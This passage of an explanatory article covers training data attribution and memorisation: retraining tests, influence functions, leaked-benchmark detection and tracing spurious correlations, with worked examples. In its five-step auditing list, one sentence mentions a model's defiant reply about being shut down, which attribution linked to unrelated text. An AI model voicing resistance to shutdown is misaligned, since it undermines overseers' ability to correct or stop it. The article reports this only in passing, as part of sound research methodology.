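A low LDS can also be partly the fault of the test. If retraining on the same subset gives different results each time, even perfect attribution scores won't match them. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, describe the effect with a formula:

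measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/*R*)

Here *R* is the number of training runs per subset, and λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets. The estimates of λ were 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and 0.19 for a question-answering model. With one run per subset, the image classifier's measured correlation would be less than half the true correlation. Estimating λ from as few as two runs per subset made it possible to correct for this. The corrected test matched the accuracy of a standard five-run test with one-half to one-fifth as many training runs.

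### What a score of 0.17 means

Dagli and colleagues compared STRIDE with other methods on four language models they pretrained on 2.7 to 18.2 billion tokens. They used 500 queries and 256 subsets, each with about 30% of the data. The table shows the average LDS by number of parameters. The two methods at the bottom measure text similarity. TF-IDF compares weighted word counts, and GTE is an ordinary embedding model.

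| Method | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | not feasible |
| LoGRA | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| GTE | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| TF-IDF | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 |

STRIDE had the best average at every size and took 9.9 hours on the largest model, compared with estimates of 52 hours for LoGRA and 116 for AirRep. (The paper also says that LoGRA couldn't run to completion on the largest model, so its score there needs some caution.)

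These are weak correlations. Dagli and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, which measures how often two rankings put a pair in the same order. For the largest model it was 0.128. If an auditor used STRIDE to predict which of two of the random subsets would leave the model with the higher loss on a query, the prediction would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The LDS also varied a lot between queries, with a standard deviation of 0.13. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about one query in ten had a negative correlation.

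Retraining noise might explain some of this. If only one model was trained on each subset, and the noise was as large as in Vary and colleagues' image classifier, the true correlation would be about 0.35. With the noise they found for GPT-2, it would be about 0.20.

Scores can be much higher in easier settings. Vary and colleagues got 0.464 with EK-FAC on GPT-2, averaging over ten models. That model has 124 million parameters and was fine-tuned on only 4,656 pieces of text, so each piece was far more likely to affect a prediction.

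An LDS of 0.17 is not enough for an auditor to name one document as the source of a prediction, and even a good score would not be. The test compares subsets containing millions of examples, so a method could do moderately well by recognising broad types of useful text without finding the right document. It could also find one decisive document and still score badly because it misjudged the small effects of everything else.

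A second test trains the model for one more step on the top-ranked examples, then checks whether the query's text becomes more probable than it does after a step on random examples. For STRIDE on the pretrained models, the average difference was at most 0.0125 in log-probability per token, and its sign varied. Dagli and colleagues count negative values as successes, but by their own formula a negative value means the chosen examples helped less than random ones. With either reading, the differences are too small to support attributing a prediction to a particular document.

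### Looking for planted leaks

Dagli and colleagues also tested whether attribution can find leaked benchmark questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on about 22,600 examples, mostly web text. The examples included 22, 45 or 68 problems from the MATH benchmark, each copied 100 times, so the leak made up between 10% and 30% of the training data. They trained nine models, three at each level.

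The models solved 82–90% of the leaked problems, on average, and 10–12% of 500 other MATH problems. The original model solved about 13% of those other problems, so Dagli and colleagues conclude that the models memorised the leaked problems without getting better at mathematics in general. But a model fine-tuned on the web text alone solved only 2.4% of the other problems. Adding the leaked problems to that text therefore raised scores on unseen problems by 7 to 9 points, perhaps because it helped preserve the model's ability to answer mathematics questions.

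They then used each leaked problem as a query and counted its copy in the training data as recovered if the attribution method gave that copy one of the 100 highest or 100 lowest scores.

| Method | Leaked copies recovered |
|---|---|
| Chance | about 1% |
| STRIDE | 32.6% |
| LoGRA | 62.1% |
| LoGRA or STRIDE | 74.2% |
| AirRep (top 10 only) | 91.9% |

The 74.2% is the share that at least one of the two methods recovered on the seven models where the researchers ran both. Both methods did far better than chance, so their scores carry some information about the leak.

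However, the definition of "recovered" is generous. In one model with 45 leaked problems, LoGRA ranked 15 copies near the top and 12 near the bottom. Its scores for those 12 imply that training on a problem made the model worse at it, which is hard to believe. The other 18 scored close to zero, possibly because a model has almost no error left on a problem it has memorised, so the gradient nearly vanishes, as it did for the two-week-old seedling. STRIDE's scores can't be negative, so its 100 lowest are all zero. Some of the copies it "recovered" were therefore ones it had estimated to have no influence.

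AirRep recovered the most copies, but it found them about equally often for problems the model had memorised (89.8%) and problems it hadn't (94.2%). The released encoder doesn't use the audited model, so AirRep was matching text rather than measuring an effect on the model. Dagli and colleagues therefore treat its result as a control. Exact text search would also have found these copies, because they were identical to the queries.

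A real auditor faces a harder problem because they don't know which questions leaked. Every query produces a top 100, whether or not its answer was in the training data. In the same model, LoGRA's highest score for a query averaged about 392,000 for leaked problems and 1.9 million for the others, so a high score did not indicate a leak. STRIDE's averages were almost the same for both groups (7.4 and 7.1). *Attribution Method Comparison*, a web page with results for five such models, reports correlations between the methods' scores and whether a problem had leaked. The correlations were 0.117 for AirRep, 0.115 for STRIDE and about zero for LoGRA. These methods may help an auditor investigate a suspected leak, but they are poor at detecting one.

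### A different question from retraining

The most basic objection to influence functions is that their derivation assumes training ended at the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which doesn't fit neural networks. A network's loss has many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The loss is flat in some directions, so the Hessian has no inverse, and curves downwards in others, so the formula can give the wrong sign. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* cites four earlier papers that found influence functions inaccurate for modern networks.

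In practice, researchers replace the Hessian with *G* + λ*I*, which always has an inverse. *G* is the *Gauss–Newton matrix*, which omits the part of the Hessian that can contribute negative curvature. The λ*I* term, known as *damping*, adds a small positive curvature in every direction. (This λ is unrelated to the noise ratio above.) *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the damped formula has a precise meaning of its own.

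Take the finished model with weights θ_s, whether or not training had converged. Now look for new weights θ that minimise:

average of *D*(new outputs, old outputs) + ε × loss on *z* + (λ/2)|θ − θ_s|²

*D* measures how far the model's outputs on the training data have moved, and the last term penalises large changes to the weights. The solution is called the *proximal Bregman response function*. The damped formula gives the exact rate at which this solution changes as ε moves away from zero. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore calls the damped formula the exact influence for a different object, not an approximation.

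Retraining shows what the model would have been like if it had never seen the example, whereas the damped formula shows how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit the example slightly less well while disturbing everything else as little as possible. Suppose a few worked solutions introduced a model to a method early in training, and it then practised the method on thousands of other problems. Adjusting the finished model to fit those solutions less well would change very little, but a model that had never seen them might have learned the method later or not at all.

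This is a good reply to the charge that influence functions are meaningless for neural networks, but it makes them less useful to an auditor. For a counterfactual score, an auditor needs to know how the prediction would change if the model were retrained without the examples in question. Auditors should also check what a method's developers compared it with. For example, *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates its estimates of group influence against the proximal Bregman response instead of retraining.

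### Shared influence and unlucky runs

The effects of separate examples often don't add up, although most methods assume they do. With 100 copies of each seedling, removing one copy of the four-week-old changes the five-week prediction by 0.0067 cm. Adding up the effects for all 100 copies gives 0.67 cm, but removing them all changes the prediction by 1.43 cm.

Redundancy can also hide influence completely. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which the model succeeds only if it trains on group 1 or 2 and also on group 3 or 4. This might happen if a question depends on two facts, each stated by a different pair of websites. Removing any one group makes no difference, so each has a leave-one-out influence of zero, but removing groups 1 and 2 together makes the model fail. Even exact leave-one-out retraining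 would miss this, as would influence functions, which only approximate it. This is a serious weakness for auditors because leaked questions often appear on several websites.

The answer can also depend on the training run. In Vary and colleagues' image classifier, retraining on the same subset caused more than three times as much variance as changing the subset. Researchers usually average over many runs or many sets of attribution scores, which gives a stable estimate of the effect an example tends to have under a given training procedure. But the deployed model came from one run, in which the example may have had an unusually large or small effect.

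### Do the scores find relevant examples?

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how much these problems matter in practice, using language models trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical pattern or supported a particular fact, and trained a second model on the rest. They then took the queries that only the original model got right and checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

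On average, the removed sentences scored higher than the rest, but results for individual queries varied a lot. For sentences such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten results contained the right pattern. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30%, while BM25, the keyword formula, scored 100%. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten contained both things the fact connected. In the model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top results for facts mentioned only one of them, such as Paris without France.

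Some of these apparent mistakes may be real influences. A model might learn about "the boy hurt himself" partly from sentences like "the boy hurt his knee". In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Sindlinger and colleagues trained 270 models on data with different groups of sentences removed. Removing the most influential sentences that didn't contain a pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern more than removing the same number of random sentences. The scores can therefore identify a group of sentences that matters, even when the group looks wrong to a person. But the researchers caution that the scores may not predict how large the effect of retraining will be.

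Sindlinger and colleagues also obtained their figures under favourable conditions. They ranked sentences by how much more each one influenced the right answer than a nearly identical wrong one, and an auditor won't always have such a pair. Ranking by influence on the right answer alone worked about as well for facts and two of the grammatical patterns, but not for the other two. They trained each model only once, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

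### From a shortlist to an experiment

Attribution scores are most useful for deciding which experiment to run. An auditor with access to the training data and enough computing power can work through five steps:

1. Make a shortlist. Choose the output to explain before looking at any scores, such as the app's 92% probability of blight for the customer's healthy leaf. Then take the top 100 or so examples from an attribution method and add those from a text or image search, since each finds examples that the other misses.
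2. Inspect the examples. Group near-duplicates together, because removing one copy may do nothing while the others remain. Look for a plausible connection to the output, but don't treat one as proof or its absence as disproof. STRIDE traced a model's defiant reply about being shut down to advice for contractors on a US government shutdown, and only an experiment could show whether that text mattered.
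3. Remove or edit a group. Removal tests whether the examples mattered at all. An edit, such as correcting a label, can show which part of them mattered. Koh and Liang's formula can estimate the effect of an edit in advance, by subtracting the influence of the old version from that of the new one.
4. Retrain the model. For a large model, it may only be practical to repeat the fine-tuning or to train a smaller model of the same design, and the conclusion then applies to that stage or that model. Use several random seeds, and give the runs with and without the group the same starting weights and data order, as the *LoRIF* experiment did. This removes some of the noise from the comparison.
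5. Compare the result with a control. Remove the same number of similar examples at random, so that any change can't be due simply to having less data.

Suppose the firm finds 40 suspicious photos and trains the app five times on each version of the data:

| Training data | Average probability of blight | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| All photos | 92% | 88–95% |
| Without 40 random photos of blighted leaves | 91% | 87–94% |
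| Without the 40 suspicious photos | 57% | 49–64% |

The 40 photos together raised the probability by about 34 points more than random ones did. The experiment doesn't show which of them was responsible, or whether the same photos caused the app's other mistakes.

If removing the suspicious photos had made no more difference than removing random ones, the scores might have been wrong, or the app might have learned the same thing from other photos. The firm could then have removed larger groups. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) did this for four passages of generated text, retraining its model without the top 20, 50 and 100 examples. The top 100 were only 0.6% of the training data.

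## Telling memorised predictions from general ones

Retraining without a group of examples shows whether a prediction depended on them. An auditor also needs to know how many examples it depended on. If an app that labels tomato leaves gets a customer's leaf right only because of one training photo, it has memorised the answer and may fail on a slightly different leaf. If hundreds of varied photos support the answer, and removing any few of them doesn't change it, the app has more likely learned something that works on new plants.

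### Scoring memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined a score for how far a classifier has memorised the label of a training example:

memorisation = P(correct on the example after training with it) − P(correct on it after training without it)

The probabilities are over repeated training runs. An ordinary photo scores close to 0, because the app would label it correctly even without that photo in its training set, while a very odd or mislabelled photo can score close to 1. Feldman also showed that the average score across the training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy, so a large gap means the model has memorised many labels.

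*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) pairs this with a second score, which applies the same subtraction to correct answers on a test item instead of on the training example itself. This second score measures the training example's influence on the test item by retraining, without an influence formula.

Suppose the firm trains 20 versions of its app with a particular photo and 20 without it. Of those trained with the photo, 18 label it correctly, compared with 5 of the others. The memorisation score is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, with a standard error of

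√(0.90 × 0.10/20 + 0.25 × 0.75/20) ≈ 0.12

The 95% interval is about 0.42 to 0.88, so the app has clearly memorised the photo, though the score is imprecise. Effects on other photos are usually smaller and take more versions to detect. For example, if 14 of the first 20 versions and 11 of the second 20 classify a customer's leaf correctly, the photo's influence on that leaf is 0.15, with a standard error of 0.15.

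Repeating this separately for each of 50,000 photos would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained every model on a random 70% of the data. Each image was in the training data for about 70% of the models, so a single set of models gave scores for all the images. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so about 1,400 models were trained with each image and 600 without it. The standard error was at most 0.025. However, the scores describe models trained on 70% of the data, and an image is more likely to be the only one of its kind in that smaller sample than in the full dataset.

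Methods that need less computation are less reliable. Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of the network on CIFAR-100, which was 720 times faster than full retraining but found only 38 images with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy, notes that a single pair of models can give an unbiased but noisy estimate.

### Removing the memorised examples

Removing memorised examples can make a model less accurate, so memorisation isn't simply a fault. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images.

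In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang then found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image by at least 0.15. These pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended this strongly on only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of that loss came from the 888 test images, on which accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

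Some of that benefit was probably leakage, given the near-duplicates Barz and Denzler found in CIFAR-100. Feldman and Zhang say influences above 0.4 almost always involved near-duplicates or photos taken together. More than 80% of the influences they found were below 0.4, and most of those involved training and test images that looked alike but came from different sets of photos. Repeating the removal experiment with a test set without duplicates would show how much memorisation helps with new images.

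### Why rare cases need memorising

Feldman's explanation starts from the *long tail* of real data, meaning the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of the total. Suppose the app's training set has one photo of a purple-leaved tomato variety, and the app can't work out the right label from green leaves. Purple leaves might make up one in every *n* photos, where *n* is the size of the training set, and then remembering the label will help some customers. Or they might be so rare that no customer will ever send one. A single photo can't show which is true, so the app does best to memorise the label either way.

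The cost of forgetting such a photo depends on how common its type is likely to be. If α is a type's share of all cases, the expected share of a type that appears exactly once in training is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Feldman calculated this for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 types, with the second most common type half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Here τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their type, so these types make up roughly 0.17 × 0.47, or 8%, of future cases. A model that did not memorise these examples and guessed among ten classes would still get a tenth of those cases right, so its error rate would be about 7 points above the lowest achievable rate of around 15%.

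The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If most labels in a dataset are correct, a model should memorise the only label it has for a rare type of leaf, even though that label will sometimes be wrong. But if a mislabelled photo shows a common type, the model can learn the right answer from the other photos, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

The argument relies on rare types being hard to predict from common ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how well such theoretical settings match typical datasets. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the idea by suppressing memorisation during training. They gave each training image an extra, random label and attached a small classifier that tried to predict it from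 the network's internal representation. Random labels follow no pattern, so the classifier could succeed only if the representation identified individual images. By the end of ordinary training on ImageNet, the classifier predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly.

Becker and colleagues then penalised the network whenever this classifier succeeded. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 points on the full ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100, which is much smaller. The penalty stopped helping when they trained on small fractions of ImageNet, but helped substantially when they added wrong labels. These results roughly fit Feldman's argument. However, penalising the last layer partly moved memorisation into earlier layers, and penalising all twelve layers did not improve accuracy, so the improvement on ImageNet may not have come from less memorisation overall.

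### When memorisation is overfitting

A photo with a high memorisation score may show a useful rare case or have the wrong label. To tell which, the auditor has to find out how training on the photo changes the app's answers on new cases.

| Effect of the memorised photo | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More correct answers on similar leaves from other plants | A useful rare case |
| More correct answers only on near-duplicates in the test set | Leakage |
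| No measurable effect on other photos | Harmless overfitting, or a rare type missing from the test set |
| More wrong answers on new leaves | Harmful overfitting, perhaps to a wrong label |

A test of 1,000 leaves is usually too small to measure the effect of a single rare photo. The firm can instead remove a group of memorised photos, retrain, and test the app on plants not used in its development. If accuracy stays the same or rises, the app was overfitting those photos. The firm should also report results for rare varieties separately, because an average can hide a large drop in accuracy on a small group.

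Memorisation can also keep a model from learning the right pattern. According to *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024), memorisation is particularly harmful when combined with a spurious correlation, because together they reduce the training error to zero too early. If the app labels most photos correctly using the grey background and memorises the exceptions, it has no training errors left to learn from.

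### Memorisation in language models

Language models predict text instead of choosing a label. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues therefore replaced the probability of a correct label with the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly. They call the resulting score *counterfactual memorisation*. For each of three datasets, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents.

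A news item written in all capitals scored 0.65, while an article about share options, built from a template that many other articles used, scored 0.04. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.39). Redundancy hides memorisation just as it hides influence, so each copy of a widely posted benchmark question scores near zero even if the model can reproduce the question word for word. The hardest documents also had low scores, because the models couldn't predict them well even after training on them.

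Zhang and colleagues also measured each document's influence on held-out texts. The largest effect in their published examples was 0.378, or about 38 more correct tokens in every hundred, and came from a copy of the same news article with a slightly different web address. Two websites' versions of one report about the Vatican had an influence of 0.12, and two different reports of the same turkey recall had 0.04. The strongest dependence on a single document was again mostly leakage. These models made 60 passes over their data and began to overfit after about five, so the scores may not apply to large models that see most documents far fewer times.

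Training 400 large models would cost too much, so Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, planted text at random in the training data of just a few. These are the paired models from the score-correction experiment described earlier. The eight main ones have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The planted text includes benchmark questions, book passages, biographies and chats. The researchers randomly chose how many copies of each item to include. Otherwise, it would be hard to tell whether a model remembered a sentence because it was repeated or because it was simple.

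The same number of copies had less effect in the larger training set. Timing also mattered, as Schaeffer and colleagues found too. When the researchers planted items only in the first quarter of training, the finished model hadn't memorised them. Planting them only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them throughout.

On three of the benchmarks, a single copy of a question in the training data was enough to raise accuracy on such questions in the models trained on 100 billion tokens, but accuracy on unseen questions from the same benchmarks improved little or not at all. The results on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, look even more like overfitting. Many of its questions come in near-identical pairs with opposite answers, such as "The ladder didn't fit in the van because the ___ was too long" and the same sentence ending in "too short". After training on one question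 of a pair, the models did worse on the other than on entirely unseen questions. They had apparently learned to associate an answer with the words the two questions share, without using the word that decides it.

Wei and colleagues also trained models on varied paraphrases instead of exact copies. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on many paraphrases of an invented person's biography recalled details from the person's name alone better than the model trained on exact copies. Varied examples seem to have produced knowledge the model could use more flexibly. But paraphrases of MMLU questions didn't help the models answer the originals. Spiesberger and colleagues' fine-tuned models, however, improved even on unseen murder mysteries. One possible reason for the difference is that fine-tuning came at the end of training and used much more concentrated data.

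### Facts and reasoning

Depending on a few training documents is not always a weakness. A model can't work out which year Yale's Beinecke Library opened, so it must have learned it from its training data. But a model that solves an arithmetic problem only because it has seen the answer will fail when the numbers change.

In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) compared these kinds of task using the Pythia models and their 207-billion-token training set. They matched phrases in each question with related phrases in its answer and counted how often the two appeared in the same training document. They calculated the rank correlation between these frequencies and the probabilities the model gave to the answer phrases.

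The correlation with frequency was above 0.35 for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and above 0.25 for the more factual subjects in MMLU. It wasn't statistically significant for translation or for the school maths problems in GSM8K. The GSM8K result is weak evidence about reasoning, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. This measure of memorisation also differs from counterfactual memorisation. A fact that appears on 10,000 web pages may produce a high correlation with frequency, but its counterfactual memorisation will be close to zero, because removing any one page would barely change the model's predictions.

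In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the individual documents that influenced the answers of a more capable pair of models from Cohere. They gave each model 40 factual questions, half of which it answered correctly, and 40 simple maths questions of kinds it usually got right. For each question, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by EK-FAC influence estimates, then searched the top 500 for the answer.

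| Model size | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Maths questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The 5 million documents did contain answers to steps of the calculation for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but the researchers found them outside the top 500. The high-ranking documents often showed a method instead. The top 100 included a formula or code for calculating the slope of a line for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers, while the answers to most factual questions depended on separate sets of documents.

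This is good evidence that the models had learned methods, at least for easy maths. But Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the pretraining data and none of the fine-tuning data, so they could have missed a few rare documents that mattered more. For the larger model, influence was also slightly more concentrated in the top documents for maths than for facts, which counts against this conclusion, though the researchers suggest it might be noise.

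Other work found more memorisation in reasoning. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) scored how much models' written reasoning relied on memorised patterns. The average score was 0.46 for applied maths and 0.38 for a simple capitalisation task. Wrong answers scored higher than right ones on unusual inputs (0.468 against 0.443) but lower on common inputs. These differences are small, but they suggest memorised patterns can mislead a model when a problem is unfamiliar.

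A model can also draw on many documents for an answer and still follow a poor rule. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which models went through a phase of answering comparison questions, such as which of two countries has the larger area, by how often each one appears in text. No single document is responsible for this, so a memorisation score wouldn't reveal it. The auditor could detect it by asking about large countries that people seldom write about.

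### Copies in generated images

For a model that generates images, the auditor wants to know whether an output is new or a copy of a training image. This is hard to judge for medical scans, because two healthy knees look much alike. Deo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage*, designed a score for MRI scans that works as follows:

1. A network trained on MRI scans converts each image into three vectors, taken from an early, a middle and a late layer. The early layer captures texture and the late one captures overall anatomy.
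2. A program rescales these vectors so that features common to all the scans don't dominate.
3. At each layer, it finds the cosine similarity between the image under test and its closest match in the training set.
4. It combines the three similarities using a geometric mean, which is low if any of them is low. Similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.62, while an ordinary average would be 0.70.
5. To find out how much similarity is normal, it repeatedly compares random halves of the training set with each other. The memorisation index is the image's similarity minus the mean from these comparisons, divided by their standard deviation.

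If the normal similarity is 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, an image with a similarity of 0.80 has an index of 3. Dividing by the standard deviation makes scores from brain, knee and spine scans easier to compare.

Deo and colleagues tested the index by replacing some test scans with training scans, either unchanged or slightly altered. The table gives the *AUC*, averaged over the three kinds of scan. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen new scan, so guessing would give 0.5.

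| Change to the copied scan | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 1.000 |
| Added noise or changed brightness | 1.000 |
| Rotated by 3 degrees | 0.871 |
| Rotated by 5 degrees | 0.758 |
| Flipped horizontally | 0.733 |
| Flipped vertically | 0.727 |

The index finds exact copies reliably but misses many rotated or flipped ones. This matters because developers often add such images to their training data, and a generator could reproduce them. Ordinary measures of image quality can't replace the index. Two common ones, FID and MMD, improved as the share of copies rose, because copied scans resemble the training set.

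The calibration may also need adjusting. A new scan should score about as high as the comparisons within the training set, but new scans averaged roughly 0.9 standard deviations lower. This could be because two random halves of the same set can share images, which would raise the similarity treated as normal. An auditor would do better to set the threshold using scans known to be new.

This experiment doesn't show how well the index detects the imperfect copies a real generator might make, because no generative model produced the copies it used. As with matching text, a close match doesn't prove memorisation. To test for that, the developer would have to retrain the generator without the patient's scans and see whether it still produces the match.

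## Tracing a spurious correlation to the examples that taught it

A model can learn a spurious correlation even when its answer draws on hundreds of varied training examples. The tomato app, for example, learned to associate a grey laboratory bench with blight from many photos, so memorisation scores would be low. The auditor has to work out what the examples behind the mistake have in common.

A photo that the app gets wrong may not show the cause of the error. Suppose a customer photographs a blighted leaf on the vine, and the app labels it "healthy" because there is no bench in the photo. The auditor then has to look for the cause in the training data.

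### The horse and the sheep

Auditors often explain a prediction with a *heat map*, which highlights the parts of an input that contributed most to the output. Heat maps work well when the misleading cue is in the input.

The best-known example comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared a deep neural network with an older kind of classifier on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of photos in 20 categories. The network was much better overall (72.1% against 60.0% on the benchmark's accuracy measure), but the two were almost equal on horses (81.6% and 80.5%). The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the bottom left corner, where many of the horse photos had a copyright tag.

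About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag. When the researchers edited it out of one photo, the older model no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the model labelled the car a horse. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the photos had been collected automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures often had a watermark. The organisers and participants missed this for years. Because the test photos had the same tags, the cue raised the older model's score instead of exposing the problem.

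Checking thousands of heat maps by eye is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar ones. The groups showed that the older model recognised horses in four ways: by the horse and rider, the hurdles at jumping competitions, the tag in portrait photos and the tag in landscape photos. The program also exposed a cue in the neural network that the researchers had missed. They had made the photos square by repeating the edge pixels to fill the borders. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use. A search of the original photos would not have found this cue, because the strips were added when the data was prepared.

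A heat map is much less useful when the cue is missing from the input, as Bacha and George (2025) show in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training photos of sheep, but not to the test photos, and fine-tuned an image network to distinguish sheep from cows. The network learned to rely on the square, so it often labelled sheep in the test photos as cows.

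They then tried to explain one of these errors. Grad-CAM, a standard heat-map method, mainly highlighted the sheep. But the training photos that ranked highest by influence showed sheep with red squares, and a heat map of the most influential one highlighted the square. Someone who saw only the first heat map might conclude that the network had used the right part of the photo and that this particular sheep was hard to classify.

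They call this second kind of map *training feature attribution*. It takes two steps:

1. Score each training photo by *S* = cos(*g*_train, *g*_test), the cosine similarity between its gradient and that of the test photo. A high score means that training on either photo would move the weights in a similar direction, and a strongly negative one means that training on the first would make the model worse on the second.
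2. For a high-ranking training photo, calculate how quickly *S* changes as each pixel changes. The pixels with the largest effect form the heat map. Averaging over many slightly noisy copies of the photo makes the map smoother.

The sheep is one example, with a conspicuous cue that the researchers had planted. They also ran a larger test on small photos of dogs, ships and cars, adding a coloured square to between 0% and 100% of the training photos of dogs. As the square became more common, the training heat maps concentrated more on it. However, the test photos were ships with the square pasted on, so an ordinary heat map might have found it too. The evidence for the harder case, where the cue is missing from the test photo, comes mostly from the sheep example.

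In another experiment, Bacha and George kept only the 20% of pixels that the map ranked highest in a training photo, replaced the rest with an average colour, and trained the model for one step on the resulting image. The loss on the test photo fell by 0.08, but rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20% instead. The maps therefore find pixels that affect what the model learns, at least for a single step of further training.

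### From a list of errors to a retrained model

An auditor who has the training data and the weights can look for a spurious correlation as follows:

1. Collect errors of the same kind. The tomato firm might find 60 blighted leaves, photographed on the vine, that the app labelled healthy.
2. Find the most influential training examples for each error, and note which ones keep appearing.
3. Look for a shared feature. Here, many of the influential photos show blighted leaves on a grey bench.
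4. Count how often the feature occurs with each label in the whole training set.
5. Remove or alter the feature, retrain, and test the new model.

For the fourth step, suppose the firm has 4,000 training photos:

| | Blighted | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey bench | 1,710 | 90 | 1,800 |
| No bench | 290 | 1,910 | 2,200 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

Half of the 4,000 photos show blight, but the share is 95% among photos with a bench (1,710 of 1,800) and 13% among photos without one. An app that used only the background would classify 3,620 photos correctly, or 90.5%.

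The count has to cover the whole training set because a list of influential examples can mislead. Of all the photos of blighted leaves, 85.5% show a bench. If 86 of the 100 most influential ones show a bench, that is about what a random selection would give.

*UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, uses the same comparison to define a spurious correlation. A label *y* and an attribute *a* form a spurious pair if *P*(*y* | *a*) ≠ *P*(*y*) in the training data. Taken literally, this definition would make blight and brown spots on the leaves a spurious pair, even though the spots are a real symptom of blight. Someone who knows about plants still has to decide which correlations will hold in customers' gardens.

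*UNMASK* also points out that a model may use only some of the correlations in its data. Before retraining anything, the firm can edit test photos to check whether the model uses a particular cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues define a *spurious score* for this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). The score is the share of inputs that switch to the class associated with the cue when someone adds it, counting only inputs that lack the cue and that the model did not already put in that class. If the firm pastes a bench behind 100 leaves that the app had labelled healthy, and 88 become "blight", the score is 0.88. Adebayo and colleagues treat a model as reliant on a cue if it scores above 0.85, and as normal if it scores below 0.1 for every cue and class they tested.

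After retraining, the firm should report accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of background and label, which researchers call *groups*. The lowest of the four figures is the *worst-group accuracy*. An overall average would mostly reflect the two large groups, where relying on the bench gives the right answer.

### When the source gives away the diagnosis

The two-by-two table can be even more extreme in real data. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers built models to detect the disease from chest X-rays. Few hospitals had published large collections of X-rays from both infected and uninfected patients, so researchers often combined collections from different places.

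DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their X-rays of infected patients came from an online collection of images taken largely from scientific publications. Their X-rays of uninfected patients came from one American hospital and were part of the same set of 112,120 that Andrew Ng's group had used for its pneumonia detector.

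| Source of X-rays | COVID-19 | No COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Online collection | 408 | 0 |
| American hospital | 0 | 112,120 |

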